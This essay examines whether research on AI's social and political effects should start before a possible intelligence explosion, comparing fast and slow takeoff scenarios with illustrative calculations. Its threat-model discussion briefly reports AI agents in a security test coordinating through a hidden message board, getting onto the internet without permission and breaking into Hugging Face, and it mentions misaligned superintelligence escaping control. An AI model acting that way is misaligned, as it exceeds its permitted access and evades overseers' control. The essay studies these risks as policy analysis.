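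| Human work in AI research | Companies stop checking and directing most of it, and progress continues | Companies still need people for the same steps |

Progress at a company with few new chips would be the most useful of these observations because it bears on both r and substitution. If software progress kept accelerating while computing power stayed the same, neither diminishing returns nor a shortage of experiments could yet be strong enough to stop the feedback. One quarter of rapid progress would not be enough to show this, because progress can be rapid at first even if the feedback is fading.

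A deliberate slowdown would complicate the comparison, because slower progress would not show that r is below 1 if companies were holding back training runs for safety reasons. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow its improvement of models. Outside researchers could allow for a slowdown by measuring how much software improves per unit of computing power and staff time, but they would need the kind of internal figures that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

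## The view that the need for advance study depends on takeoff speed

Nobody yet knows how fast a takeoff would be, and some people think that whether research on AI's social effects is worth doing now depends on the speed. Some argue that a fast takeoff makes advance study urgent because society would have no time to learn from its mistakes, while a slow takeoff would let the research wait. Others argue that a fast takeoff makes the research pointless because nobody could steer what followed.

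### A century of change in a decade

The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a detailed case for urgency in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and political upheavals of 1925 to 2025 had happened in the ten years after 1925. Physicists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. Astronauts land on the Moon in 1929. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a 24-hour deadline would have led them to choose a quite different and much riskier course.

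Human thought can't speed up tenfold, and neither can many institutions. If people could think, argue and vote ten times as fast, the same events would simply take less time. MacAskill and Moorhouse instead suggest picturing a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. New weapons and medicines arrive on schedule, but voters, judges and generals have a tenth of the usual time to think about them.

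This would be dangerous because societies often learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it. Cars were common in the United States by the 1920s, but federal law didn't require seat belts in new ones until 1968. If society still took forty years to learn such a lesson while technology advanced ten times as fast, there would be four centuries' worth of progress at the old pace before the equivalent law passed.

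MacAskill and Moorhouse expect an acceleration of this kind because they estimate that the amount of research AI can do is growing about 25-fold a year, while the amount people do is growing about 4 per cent a year. If AI and human researchers did equal amounts of research one year, the combined total would be 13 times as large the next year on those trends. Progress would speed up by less, because of diminishing returns and slow experiments. They expect drug development to gain less than mathematics.

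A century of change in a decade doesn't require a fast takeoff. AI could take five years to get from human level to superintelligence, which is slow by the usual convention, and still bring a century's worth of inventions within ten years. In this argument, preparation is urgent because technology would change much faster than institutions, which could also happen in a slow takeoff.

### Which problems could wait for a superintelligence

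MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could shape the future for a long time. One is the risk that AI systems escape human control, but most of the others would remain even if every system did exactly what its owner wanted.

Many people who expect superintelligence think only alignment needs work beforehand, and see little need to study those other problems now. They argue that if the first superintelligence is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend, it will take over and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them.

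MacAskill and Moorhouse accept part of this. If AI will soon transform the search for new drugs, a chemist who screens candidates by hand today can help patients only in the years before then. But they think some problems will arise too early to leave to a superintelligence. For example, a small group might seize a country with the help of AI that is powerful but not yet superintelligent. The group would then control a later superintelligence, so nobody else could use it to restore the balance of power.

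Other problems arise later but can only be solved early. Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty, and a superintelligent adviser might not make them agree much sooner. Elected leaders and company heads usually hold office for years, so those in power when a takeoff begins may still be in power throughout it. They will also rely mostly on what they already know, since they may have no time to study the subject once the takeoff has begun.

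Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. Suppose the United States has an 80 per cent chance and China a 20 per cent chance, and the winner could take everything. Both might prefer to agree in advance to split the resulting wealth and power 80 to 20, whoever wins, because the first fifth is worth more to a country than the last fifth. If the value of a share rises with its square root, and everything is worth 1, a guaranteed fifth is worth 0.45 to China, compared with 0.2 for a one-in-five chance of everything. The United States gains too, from 0.8 to 0.89. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share. It may also be strong enough to break an earlier promise, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such commitments credible would be very challenging.

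Early work could also change what kind of help a superintelligence gives and who can ask for it. For instance, if an AI system is told to obey both the US Constitution and the president, someone has to decide what it should do when the president gives an order that may be unconstitutional. Leaving the question to the system wouldn't avoid the decision, because its answer would depend on how people had already trained it.

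The table applies these tests to some of the challenges:

| Challenge | Example | Whether it could wait |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration of power | A ruler with an army of loyal robots no longer needs public support | No, because someone could seize power before superintelligence exists |
| Destructive weapons | Engineered germs, or swarms of insect-sized drones | Probably not, because the weapons may arrive before AI that can protect people from them |
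| Damage to public debate | Cheap, personalised arguments for any falsehood | Probably not, because AI may learn to mislead people before it can help them govern such systems |
| Digital minds | Whether deleting one of a thousand nearly identical copies counts as a death | Not entirely, because early laws and customs may last |
| Resources in space | One company claims the most valuable asteroids | Not entirely, because countries will probably make major new agreements by about 2027, and the last one has lasted nearly 60 years |
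| Atomically precise manufacturing | Machines that build objects atom by atom | Mostly yes, because it will probably come late, though a few people should become experts now |

These judgements depend on the order in which AI gains different abilities, which is hard to predict. If AI became a brilliant negotiator years before it could help anyone design a weapon, more of the work could wait. The tests are still more useful than a general rule about fast or slow takeoffs, because they show that even in the same takeoff, one problem may need attention now while another can wait.

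### A window that may close

In September 2026, Chan, Winter and colleagues argued in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that governments must prepare their responses in advance, because progress during an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. They warned that once an explosion begins, "the window for action may close". Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI.

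They calculate that AI progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay as high as some estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appears. The European Union took more than three years to turn its AI Act from a proposal into law. At ten times today's pace, AI would make more than thirty years of progress in that time.

Faster research could also help attackers more than defenders. AI might speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and inject each person individually. In computer security, where both attack and defence are mostly digital, the two sides could keep pace.

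Chan and colleagues also fear that people would lose the chance to notice and correct problems as AI took over more of the research. They cite an incident from July 2026, when OpenAI had about 1,200 AI agents work on computer-security tests in isolation from one another. Agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Political safeguards could also fail, because courts, legislatures and rival states can't check a government or company that can vastly out-think and outmanoeuvre them.

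Most of the measures Chan and colleagues propose are institutional. Companies would report to governments how much of their research is done by AI and how fast their models are improving. Governments would prepare ways to slow or pause automated research, emergency plans for mass unemployment or a loss of control, and legal limits on their own use of AI. Chan and colleagues argue that this work has to begin early because such safeguards can take years to establish.

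They don't claim to know that the window will close. They accept that AI could surpass people in mathematics and computer security long before it does in most other fields, and that experiments and supply chains could delay its effects. AI might also speed up work on safety. Any of these would give governments more time. Clark and Pachocki work for companies that the proposed rules would cover, so their support isn't simply self-interested, though large companies can sometimes bear the cost of regulation more easily than smaller rivals.

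A government can prepare for an intelligence explosion without being sure that one is coming, because it can write a plan now and activate it only if the evidence justifies it. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly suggest agreeing in advance on an event that would mark the start of an explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. The effort wasted on an unused emergency plan is small compared with the harm of having no plan when one is needed.

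### Whether study could wait if takeoff is slow

If advance study is urgent because time is short, a slow takeoff should make it less urgent. Yampolskiy lists this among the common reasons for not worrying about AI, and answers that nobody knows how fast takeoff will be, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. That answer doesn't show that early study would be useful if takeoff were slow. His comparison with climate change gives a better reason to start early. He likens a soft takeoff to warming by a few degrees over a century, and a hard one to warming by 100 degrees in a week. Even with gradual warming, waiting has made the problem harder to solve, because power stations last for decades and greenhouse gases build up.

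In his 2014 book, Bostrom gave a stronger argument for waiting. He expected most preparations made before a slow takeoff to become obsolete, because better solutions would emerge during it. For example, an economist who spent 2014 designing a retraining scheme for lorry drivers might have done better to wait, since AI became good at writing and programming first.

In the same year, Ord's *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explained more generally when such work is best done. An existential risk is one that threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Distant problems are hard to see clearly, which Ord calls "nearsightedness", so someone who starts early may work on the wrong risk or the wrong solution. They may also do by hand what later tools would make easy. So, other things being equal, an hour of work is worth more the later it is done.

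But Ord thinks some kinds of work are worth more if people do them early:

- Course setting means finding out which problems deserve attention. A field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it finds out sooner.
- Self-improvement means gaining lasting skills or influence. A lawyer who learns how AI systems work at 30 can use that knowledge for longer than one who learns it at 55.
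- Growth means attracting more people or money. Ord thinks an hour spent on this early could well produce a hundred hours of later work.
- Serial depth means that some research has many stages that must follow one another, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord is least certain about this one.

Ord thinks it quite plausible that specific research done decades early has less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while early work on a field's growth or direction has ten times as much. If both figures are relative to the same hour of later research, building a field early is worth over a hundred times as much as working on its detailed problems early. These are guesses, and Ord notes that the two kinds of work can overlap. Some detailed research has to come first to show whether a risk is real and to attract serious academics. A study of how past governments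 taxed sudden fortunes might not yield the right tax on AI companies, but it could train the economists who later design one.

Ord's analysis supports only part of the claim that study can wait, because our nearsightedness about a problem depends on how far away it is, not on how quickly it unfolds. If a slow takeoff began next year, its first effects would already be close enough to study in detail. A detailed plan written today for a fast takeoff in 2070 would probably be out of date by then. People who say a slow takeoff leaves plenty of time often assume that it is also a long way off.

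The expected date has come closer since Ord wrote in 2014. He used surveys in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040 or 2050, then about 25 to 35 years away. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord gives his own median as 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of science and technology and could take over the world if misaligned. His 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years. Some problems may therefore be near enough for detailed work, while others may be decades away.

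In that essay, Ord also argues against waiting until the date becomes clear. He expects the uncertainty to last until shortly before the events, when only the crudest responses will still be possible. He compares a government that assumes AI will arrive late to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as though it won't. He recommends that governments and universities do more to prepare for an early arrival, but also that some people start projects that will produce results only after many years. When he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, Dafoe was still trying to found the field of "AI governance". It now has hundreds of practitioners, and many governments want their advice.

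### Whether society will pick up the slack

Brian Tomasik wrote in 2014, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that thinking about AI policy well ahead of time was probably valuable. But he didn't think one person's contribution would make an enormous difference, partly because society would "pick up the slack" as the subject became more prominent. If AI suddenly attracted many more engineers, he expected the number of people studying its safety and ethics to multiply too.

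He soon proved right about publicity. In February 2015 he added that, after Bostrom's book, nearly every major news outlet had covered the risks of AI, far sooner than he had imagined. But this coverage did not guarantee that people would prepare. More than ten years later, Chan and colleagues found that the mandatory reporting rules either did not adequately cover companies' use of AI in their own research or did not specify what to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that almost nobody had tried to work out what legal protections digital people could have.

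Tomasik's point is good advice for one researcher choosing a subject, who may achieve more by avoiding questions that hundreds of others will soon study. It is bad advice for society as a whole, because those questions will be studied only if some people start work on them, and those people will do better if earlier researchers have left them useful ideas.

Tomasik also discusses an argument by Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord for concentrating on hard takeoffs even if soft ones are more likely. A hard takeoff would give society less warning, so fewer people would be working on the problem when it came, and each extra person would matter more. Suppose a hard takeoff has a 20 per cent chance, and a year of early research aimed at it would be worth 5 units if it happened, while a year aimed at a soft takeoff would be worth 1 unit if that happened instead. Preparing for a hard takeoff is then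 worth 1 unit on average (0.2 × 5), compared with 0.8 for a soft one (0.8 × 1). If the chance of a hard takeoff is only 10 per cent, preparing for a soft one is worth more, at 0.9 units compared with 0.5.

Tomasik replies that hard takeoffs may be too unlikely for this argument to succeed, and that starting early could do a lot to shape a soft one. He also thinks finding out which futures are likely is more important than estimating the value of work in each. He suggests that a medieval philosopher who carefully ranked acts of devotion by how much they would please God would have achieved less than one who asked whether God existed. He thinks it might be best to concentrate on scenarios in which human-level AI takes over within a few years, a pace between the usual pictures of a fast and a slow takeoff.

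Even in a slow takeoff, he expects some early work to last. Mathematicians worked out the limits of important computer algorithms decades ago, and those limits still apply. He thinks some work in philosophy and policy will also go out of date more slowly than technical designs. Early ideas can also affect public debate for a long time, as the *Terminator* films still do. So the argument for waiting is convincing only for detailed plans that depend on facts nobody has yet.

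### Whether anyone could steer a fast takeoff

Tomasik asks who would shape the outcome of self-improving AI, and the answer could reverse the case for urgency. If a few developers would control what happened, he thinks people who want to do good should try to influence those developers, or the generals and executives above them. If society as a whole would shape the technology, laws, institutions and thinkers outside engineering would matter much more. On this view, social research is most useful in a slow takeoff.

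The economist Noah Smith goes further in his newsletter, Noahpinion. In November 2026 he argued that if an intelligence explosion is possible, it will happen, and people can probably do little to affect its outcome. He thinks slowing AI progress beforehand would delay the explosion by only a few years. Halving the pace might move it from 2028 to 2030, or from 2032 to 2037. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and Smith thinks that is impossible. He quotes Vernor Vinge's 1993 argument that automation's competitive advantages are so great that a country that bans it merely ensures that someone else gets it first.

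Smith doesn't expect alignment research to help either. He thinks it could keep up with steady progress but would immediately fall behind in an explosion. A superintelligence might then make rapid discoveries about alignment, but it would decide for itself what values to have. If that is right, studying who should own such a system or how voters should control it would be useless, because neither group could control it.

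Smith identifies a real weakness in proposals that aim only to delay an explosion. If nobody uses the extra time, society will be as unprepared in 2030 as it would have been in 2028. But even in two more years, a government could pass a law, train officials or complete part of a treaty, and it could do these things faster if researchers had already worked out the details. Smith grants that a few years "isn't nothing", and advance study could help make them valuable.

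He also assumes that a slowdown would change only when the explosion starts. Chan and colleagues propose limits during the explosion, such as a cap on how much AI's abilities may grow in a given period. An early software explosion would run in data centres that people still owned and powered, so they might be able to restrict how many chips the automated researchers could use. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that starting an explosion earlier could make it gentler, because automated researchers would have fewer software improvements left to find all at once. Competition between companies or countries could make any of these ideas fail, but Smith would need to show that all of them must fail.

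Vinge's argument also doesn't show that people's decisions won't matter. He warned that if one country held back, another would get the technology first, which is a reason for concern only if the outcome depends on who builds it. Even if an explosion were inevitable, people could still decide where it happened, who owned the technology and what its first instructions were.

### Whether only the first system's design would matter

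In a less pessimistic version of the futility argument, people can influence a fast takeoff, but only through the design of the first system. If engineers get its values right, the argument goes, the system will handle everything that follows. In the most hopeful form of this claim, Sarma argued in 2017 that well-designed systems would disrupt society less in a hard takeoff than in a soft one.

This would work only if the systems' values stayed sound as the systems improved. Sarma acknowledges that a soft takeoff may give people a chance to intervene if the first systems have serious flaws. Whether a hard takeoff is better or worse than a soft one could therefore depend on whether the design is good. Someone who isn't sure that it is can't use the argument to favor a hard takeoff.

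Even a perfect design would not remove every conflict. In the same paper, Sarma imagines two people who each want an apple. If there are two apples, both can have one, but if there is only one, conflict may be unavoidable. A superintelligence could make many goods plentiful, but it couldn't give two countries sole control of the same territory or make two candidates president at the same time. Someone would have to decide how it should treat such competing claims, and a law or constitution could influence that decision before anyone built the system.

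Design therefore includes social questions. Engineers may find a way to make a system follow a set of rules, but they still need to know who should write the rules and whether the system's owner may change them later. Two systems could be equally reliable, but one might obey whoever ran the company while the other refused any order to help a small group take over the government. These systems would lead to very different societies, even if both takeoffs lasted only a weekend.

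### Decisions that come before takeoff

Suppose a takeoff begins in June 2031 and lasts two weeks. The company that starts it already has owners, a board and a contract with its government, and its engineers have written the rules its AI follows. Other people have voted on the laws the company must obey, chosen the officials who can give it orders and decided which foreign companies may buy the best chips. Perhaps nobody outside the company could change any of this during those two weeks, but many people could have changed it in the years before.

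The futility argument therefore shows at most that research started during a fast takeoff would come too late, which is a reason to start it earlier. A fast takeoff also makes early decisions more important, because a mistake in the company's rules that a court might correct over ten years could become permanent within two weeks.

Some people can influence these decisions only for a limited time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that machine-learning researchers now have considerable power over AI companies because they can choose where to work. They suggest that researchers could form a union and refuse to work for any company or government that crossed agreed limits. Most of that power would disappear once AI could do their jobs, so the researchers would need to agree on the limits before then.

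This reply to the futility argument fails if a superintelligence would escape all human control whatever people decided beforehand. Nobody knows how likely that is, but even if the chance were 70 per cent, advance study could still be useful in the other 30 per cent of cases. A larger practical difficulty is that owners and governments may break rules they accepted earlier. Researchers therefore need to consider how quickly a rule would take effect as well as whether it is fair. A regulator who must hold a month of hearings before ordering a pause would be too late to affect a two-week takeoff, but a limit already built into the data centre on how many chips automated researchers may use could apply from the first hour.

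## The view that advance study is worthwhile at any takeoff speed

A government that accepts the arguments about urgency or futility must guess how fast takeoff will be before deciding what to fund. Other arguments for advance study are meant to hold at any takeoff speed. AI may change society greatly before it becomes superintelligent, laws take years to write and enforce, and a technology gets harder to steer as people come to rely on it. If all this is true whether takeoff is slow or fast, the work should start now.

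### Effects that come before superintelligence

Brundage thought Bostrom's 2014 book had refuted what Bostrom called the "null hypothesis", that people can ignore the risks of future AI for now. He also expected the book to be useful even if superintelligence never arrived, because it helps designers of weaker systems avoid ethical mistakes. He repeated an example from Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong, in which people tell a machine to keep them safe and happy and it seals them in concrete coffins on heroin drips. A benefits office could make a milder version of this mistake today by rewarding an AI system for closing claims quickly, because the system may learn to reject the complicated ones.

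This argument justifies studying the AI that exists or soon will, but not superintelligence. A sceptic could accept all of it and still work only on today's credit-scoring software. The economist Noah Smith goes further, arguing that steady progress could be just as transformative as an intelligence explosion, in the Noahpinion essay that doubts anyone could steer one. He points out that nobody counts AI's recent leap in mathematics as an explosion. If progress continues at this rate, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years.

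Smith also doubts that smooth progress in AI would bring smooth change in the economy. Firms usually adopt a technology once it is useful enough to pay for itself, and its contribution to productivity is then quick and brief. He cites research that found this pattern with electricity and with computer-controlled machines. If an AI system handled 90 per cent of insurance claims correctly, checking its work might cost too much for any insurer to want it. At 99 per cent, several insurers might switch in the same year, and their claims handlers would face a sudden change even though the system had improved gradually. A slow takeoff could therefore include many sudden changes of this kind.

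The most detailed evidence of an effect on jobs so far comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how far a language model could take over their tasks. From November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, to June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. The number of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the rest, compared with 15 per cent a year earlier.

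This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. The declines were largest in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people mainly use it to help with their work. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. One possible reason is that AI has learned what is in textbooks and manuals, which is much of what a new graduate offers, while experienced staff also know things that nobody has written down.

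The same study contains strong evidence against a wider jobs crisis. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn that they haven't shown AI caused the gap among young workers. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap also shrinks after adjusting for education and is smaller in national surveys.

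Fortune (2026) reported that Google economists blamed interest rates for the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues answer that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, adds that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. AI is therefore a plausible but unproven cause of at least part of the gap.

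In July 2026, Smith himself had written in Noahpinion's *What will more intelligence actually do for us?* that little had changed. He was willing to say that artificial general intelligence, or even superintelligence, had arrived, yet people still commuted, sat at computers and collected their pay. Productivity was growing decently but not amazingly, and the United States had slightly more long-distance lorry drivers than ten years earlier. Nearly half of American workers now use AI, according to surveys that Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, so the lack of upheaval isn't simply due to a lack of users. It may mean that the large effects are late, or will be smaller than many people expect.

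Some harms don't depend on widespread adoption. In July 2026, AI agents that were far from superintelligent broke into Hugging Face's systems during another company's security test. Liability under computer-crime laws usually depends on whether a person meant to gain access, and it is unclear how these laws should apply to a break-in that no person intended. The agents were working on hacking tasks, so the incident is weak evidence about how office software will behave. But it shows that a legal question about autonomous machines can matter in practice years before anyone builds a superintelligence.

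The evidence so far for large effects before superintelligence is suggestive. It is strong enough to justify studying particular groups and laws, but it doesn't show that mass unemployment is coming. However, if the institutions that would use the results need years to act, researchers can't wait for conclusive evidence before they start.

### How long institutions take

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known attempt to regulate AI as a whole. Its history shows how long the process can take even without a crisis or a change of government:

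| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2021 | The European Commission proposes the law |
| December 2023 | Negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agree on its main terms |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | Its bans on a few uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour, start to apply |
| August 2025 | Makers of general-purpose models have to meet their first duties |
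| August 2026 | The Commission gains the power to fine those makers |
| December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants, start to apply, 16 months later than first planned |
| August 2028 | Duties start for high-risk AI in products that other safety laws cover, a year later than first planned |

The first high-risk duties apply more than six and a half years after the proposal. Even a slow takeoff of five years could begin and end within that time. If a legislature waited for human-level AI before drafting a law, superintelligence might arrive before the law applied. Only a takeoff of several decades would give the legislature time to watch the effects, debate them and legislate at its normal pace.

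Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the British government announced that it would pay most of the wages of workers the pandemic had left idle, and employers could apply within about a month. It could move quickly partly because the tax office already received regular payroll records. A government that had to build such a system first would have taken far longer. Even before anyone knows which emergency is coming, advance study can identify the records, offices and legal powers a country would need.

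The AI Act also shows the risk of starting with too much detail. The 2021 proposal focused on particular uses of AI and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and legislators had to add such rules during negotiations. Starting earlier gave them a draft to amend but didn't help them foresee ChatGPT, which soon dominated the debate.

### Technologies that become hard to steer

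Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, called this problem the "dilemma of control". The harms of a technology often become clear only after firms, jobs and habits depend on it, and by then many people have reasons to resist change. In his example, it would have been fairly easy in 1908 to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution they would cause. By the time the pollution was obvious, millions of people needed their cars to get to work.

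This half of the dilemma is a reason to begin early, especially in a slow takeoff, which gives people more time to become dependent on a system as well as to learn about it. Suppose a city's courts start using one company's AI to draft judgments. They could stop after two weeks without much trouble, but after ten years they may have dismissed their clerks, adapted their files to the company's software and appointed judges who have never written a judgment unaided.

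The other half of the dilemma is the strongest objection to advance study. Collingridge summarized it as "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Technology Liberation Front, 2018). If that is true of AI, researchers who start early will often prepare for the wrong problems. The computer scientist Michael Littman applied the same idea to AI safety in a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy. He did not object to exploring the possibilities, but he compared designing specific safeguards to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars.

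Littman's comparison is a good argument against preparing detailed designs in advance, but a much weaker one against setting up institutions. Britain required owners to register cars and drivers to hold licences from 1904, before anyone had designed an airbag. Those rules didn't depend on how an engine worked or how fast later cars would go. They made it possible to find out who was responsible after an accident, and later governments could add driving tests and insurance to the same system. A register of companies that use AI to do AI research could be similarly useful, because officials would need it whatever the next model can do.

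Collingridge wanted people to make decisions they could later correct, rather than rely on better forecasting. In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling list several of his suggestions, including keeping options open, making systems less sensitive to error and managing how a technology becomes entrenched. He preferred many small units to a few huge ones, because a mistake in a small unit is easier to undo. The courts in the example could follow this advice without predicting what will go wrong. They could buy from two suppliers, keep their files in a format that both can read and have judges write one judgment in ten themselves.

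Researchers have had more than forty years to compare Collingridge's dilemma with experience. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews how industrial democracies have managed dangers to health, safety and the environment, and concludes that the dilemma is real but less disabling than its strongest versions suggest. Governments let millions of polluting cars onto the road and cleaned them up later, which was possible because the pollutants were familiar even when the technology was new. Regulating after the fact works only if the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

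Nuclear power is an even clearer test, because Collingridge thought it illustrated his dilemma best. The review counts it as a success. It compares about 4,000 projected early deaths from radiation after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with an estimated 13,200 deaths from American coal power in 2010 alone. Operators managed the danger with several independent layers of protection, and they had only a small number of plants to watch. Collingridge's worry about nuclear power therefore illustrates how hard it is to foresee which technology will do the most harm.

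The review finds that societies have struggled most with newly discovered kinds of danger, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond, and with technologies that are widespread and hard to define. AI's effects on work and politics seem to fit all three descriptions. But the largest AI systems still come from a few companies with enormous data centres, which makes these systems more like nuclear plants. Rules about what happens inside those companies may therefore be easier to enforce than rules about what millions of users do with the products. Some of AI's effects would also be familiar in form, since a family that loses its income needs help with the rent whether a machine or a recession caused the loss.

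Genus and Stirling also warn that work on responsible innovation can shrink to deciding how to carry out a plan that powerful interests have already chosen, without asking whether a different plan would be better. For example, an AI company could pay for a study of how to retrain the workers its products replace, but not let the researchers ask whether those workers should be replaced. Advance study can do little to prevent entrenchment if the companies that benefit from entrenchment choose the research questions.

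### A test with invented numbers

These arguments show that early work can be useful in a slow takeoff, but not how much its value depends on the speed. A simple calculation can make that clearer. For each scenario,

value of study = probability × stakes × chance that study changes the outcome × share of the work others would not do in time

All the inputs in the table below are invented, and the stakes are in arbitrary units. In the fast scenario, the stakes are high because society has little chance to correct mistakes. Most of the research won't happen in time unless someone starts now, but it is also less likely to change the outcome because events move so quickly.

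| Scenario | Probability | Stakes | Chance that study changes the outcome | Share others would not do in time | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 0.2 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0018 |
| Slow takeoff | 0.6 | 5 | 0.004 | 0.3 | 0.0036 |
| No superintelligence | 0.2 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| Total | 1 | | | | 0.0057 |

Suppose new evidence rules out a fast takeoff, and its probability of 0.2 moves to the slow scenario. The slow scenario is then worth 0.0048, and the total falls by about a tenth, to 0.0051. With these inputs, advance study is nearly as valuable without any chance of a fast takeoff.

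The result is very different if others would do all but 5 per cent of the work in time in the other two scenarios. The total then falls from 0.00245 to 0.00085 when the fast takeoff is excluded, a loss of about 65 per cent. The next table repeats the calculation for other values of the share left undone in those two scenarios, keeping it at 0.9 for a fast takeoff.

| Share others would not do in time (slow takeoff or no superintelligence) | Total with a 0.2 chance of fast takeoff | Total after moving that chance to slow takeoff | Change |
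|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00245 | 0.00085 | Down 65% |
| 0.3 | 0.0057 | 0.0051 | Down 10.5% |
| 0.45 | 0.00765 | 0.00765 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.0135 | 0.0153 | Up 13% |

At 0.45, takeoff speed makes no difference to the value of study. Above that, study is worth more in a slow takeoff than in a fast one because it is more likely to change what happens. The futility argument leads to a similar result. If research could do nothing in a fast takeoff, ruling out a fast takeoff would raise the total from 0.0039 to 0.0051 in the original example.

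The research could still be worth funding even if its value fell by 65 per cent. If one unit of stakes were worth £1 trillion, the total would fall from £2.45 billion to £850 million, which would still justify a £200 million programme. Takeoff speed can therefore greatly change the value of advance study without changing the decision to fund it.

The crucial share of the work, the part that others wouldn't do in time, varies greatly between subjects. Many researchers already measure AI's effect on jobs. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly dashboard of employment by age and exposure to AI, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite more than a dozen other recent studies. One more researcher counting lost jobs may add little. This work is still young, as the title of Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first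 inning* implies, but it has funding, data and an audience.

By contrast, hardly anyone had worked on legal protection for digital people by 2025. Even in the same slow takeoff, the share of the work that others would leave undone could be 0.05 for employment statistics and 0.9 for digital people. A funder can often find out in an afternoon how many people work on a subject, but can't look up how fast takeoff will be.

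### Who needs the results

Takeoff speed makes more difference to who would use advance study. In the terms of Tomasik's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a fast takeoff that ran on software in existing data centres would probably leave a few developers in control. The people who needed the research might be a few hundred company directors, engineers, officials and judges. They would need it in a form they could use at once, such as a draft court order ready for a judge to sign, which would help them more than a book.

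In a slow takeoff, many more people would have a say than in a fast one, including teachers, trade unions, local councils and voters. They would need evidence they could debate, and researchers would have time to correct it. Some work could serve both audiences. For example, a public inquiry into who may give orders to a company's AI could produce a model rule for the company's directors and explain to voters why the rule is necessary.

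Tomasik thinks wide attention could bring more reflection, more negotiation and public pressure against an arms race, but it could also speed up the race or lead frightened voters to demand measures that make things worse. Bostrom's book gives another reason to choose an audience carefully. Individuals may have more influence if governments are late to notice what is happening, so activists might plan mainly for that case even if they think it less likely.

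Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Quickly, There's No Time* that a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027 or if it has no fallback in case superintelligence takes longer. A research institute could follow this advice by first writing a short emergency plan, then spending most of its time on questions that take longer to study.

Takeoff speed also affects which kinds of safeguard are worth studying. In the stock market crash of May 2010, prices fell too quickly for people to understand what was happening, and an automatic circuit breaker stopped the spiral by pausing trade. Tomasik cites this as an example of a fast machine solving a problem that other fast machines had created. The circuit breaker's designers had worked it out slowly and in advance. A fast takeoff would need more automatic safeguards like this, while inspectors and courts could handle more of the problems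 in a slow one.

### The near-term and long-term divide

Researchers who study AI and society have often seemed split between a near-term camp, which works on problems such as privacy, biased algorithms and self-driving car accidents, and a long-term camp, which works on advanced AI. Each has accused the other of neglecting what matters most. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the reply that companies are already spending huge sums on more capable AI, so a better comparison would be planning to move humanity to Mars without deciding what people would breathe.

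Much of the disagreement comes from the unclear terms "near-term" and "long-term." Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, show that these labels mix up four separate choices. Researchers can focus on today's AI or much more capable systems, immediate effects or distant ones, well-understood problems or speculative ones, and extreme risks or risks of every size. These choices don't always go together. For example, the fall in hiring of young workers may come from AI that already exists, but its most serious effects could appear in the 2040s, when the people who never got a first job would have been running departments.

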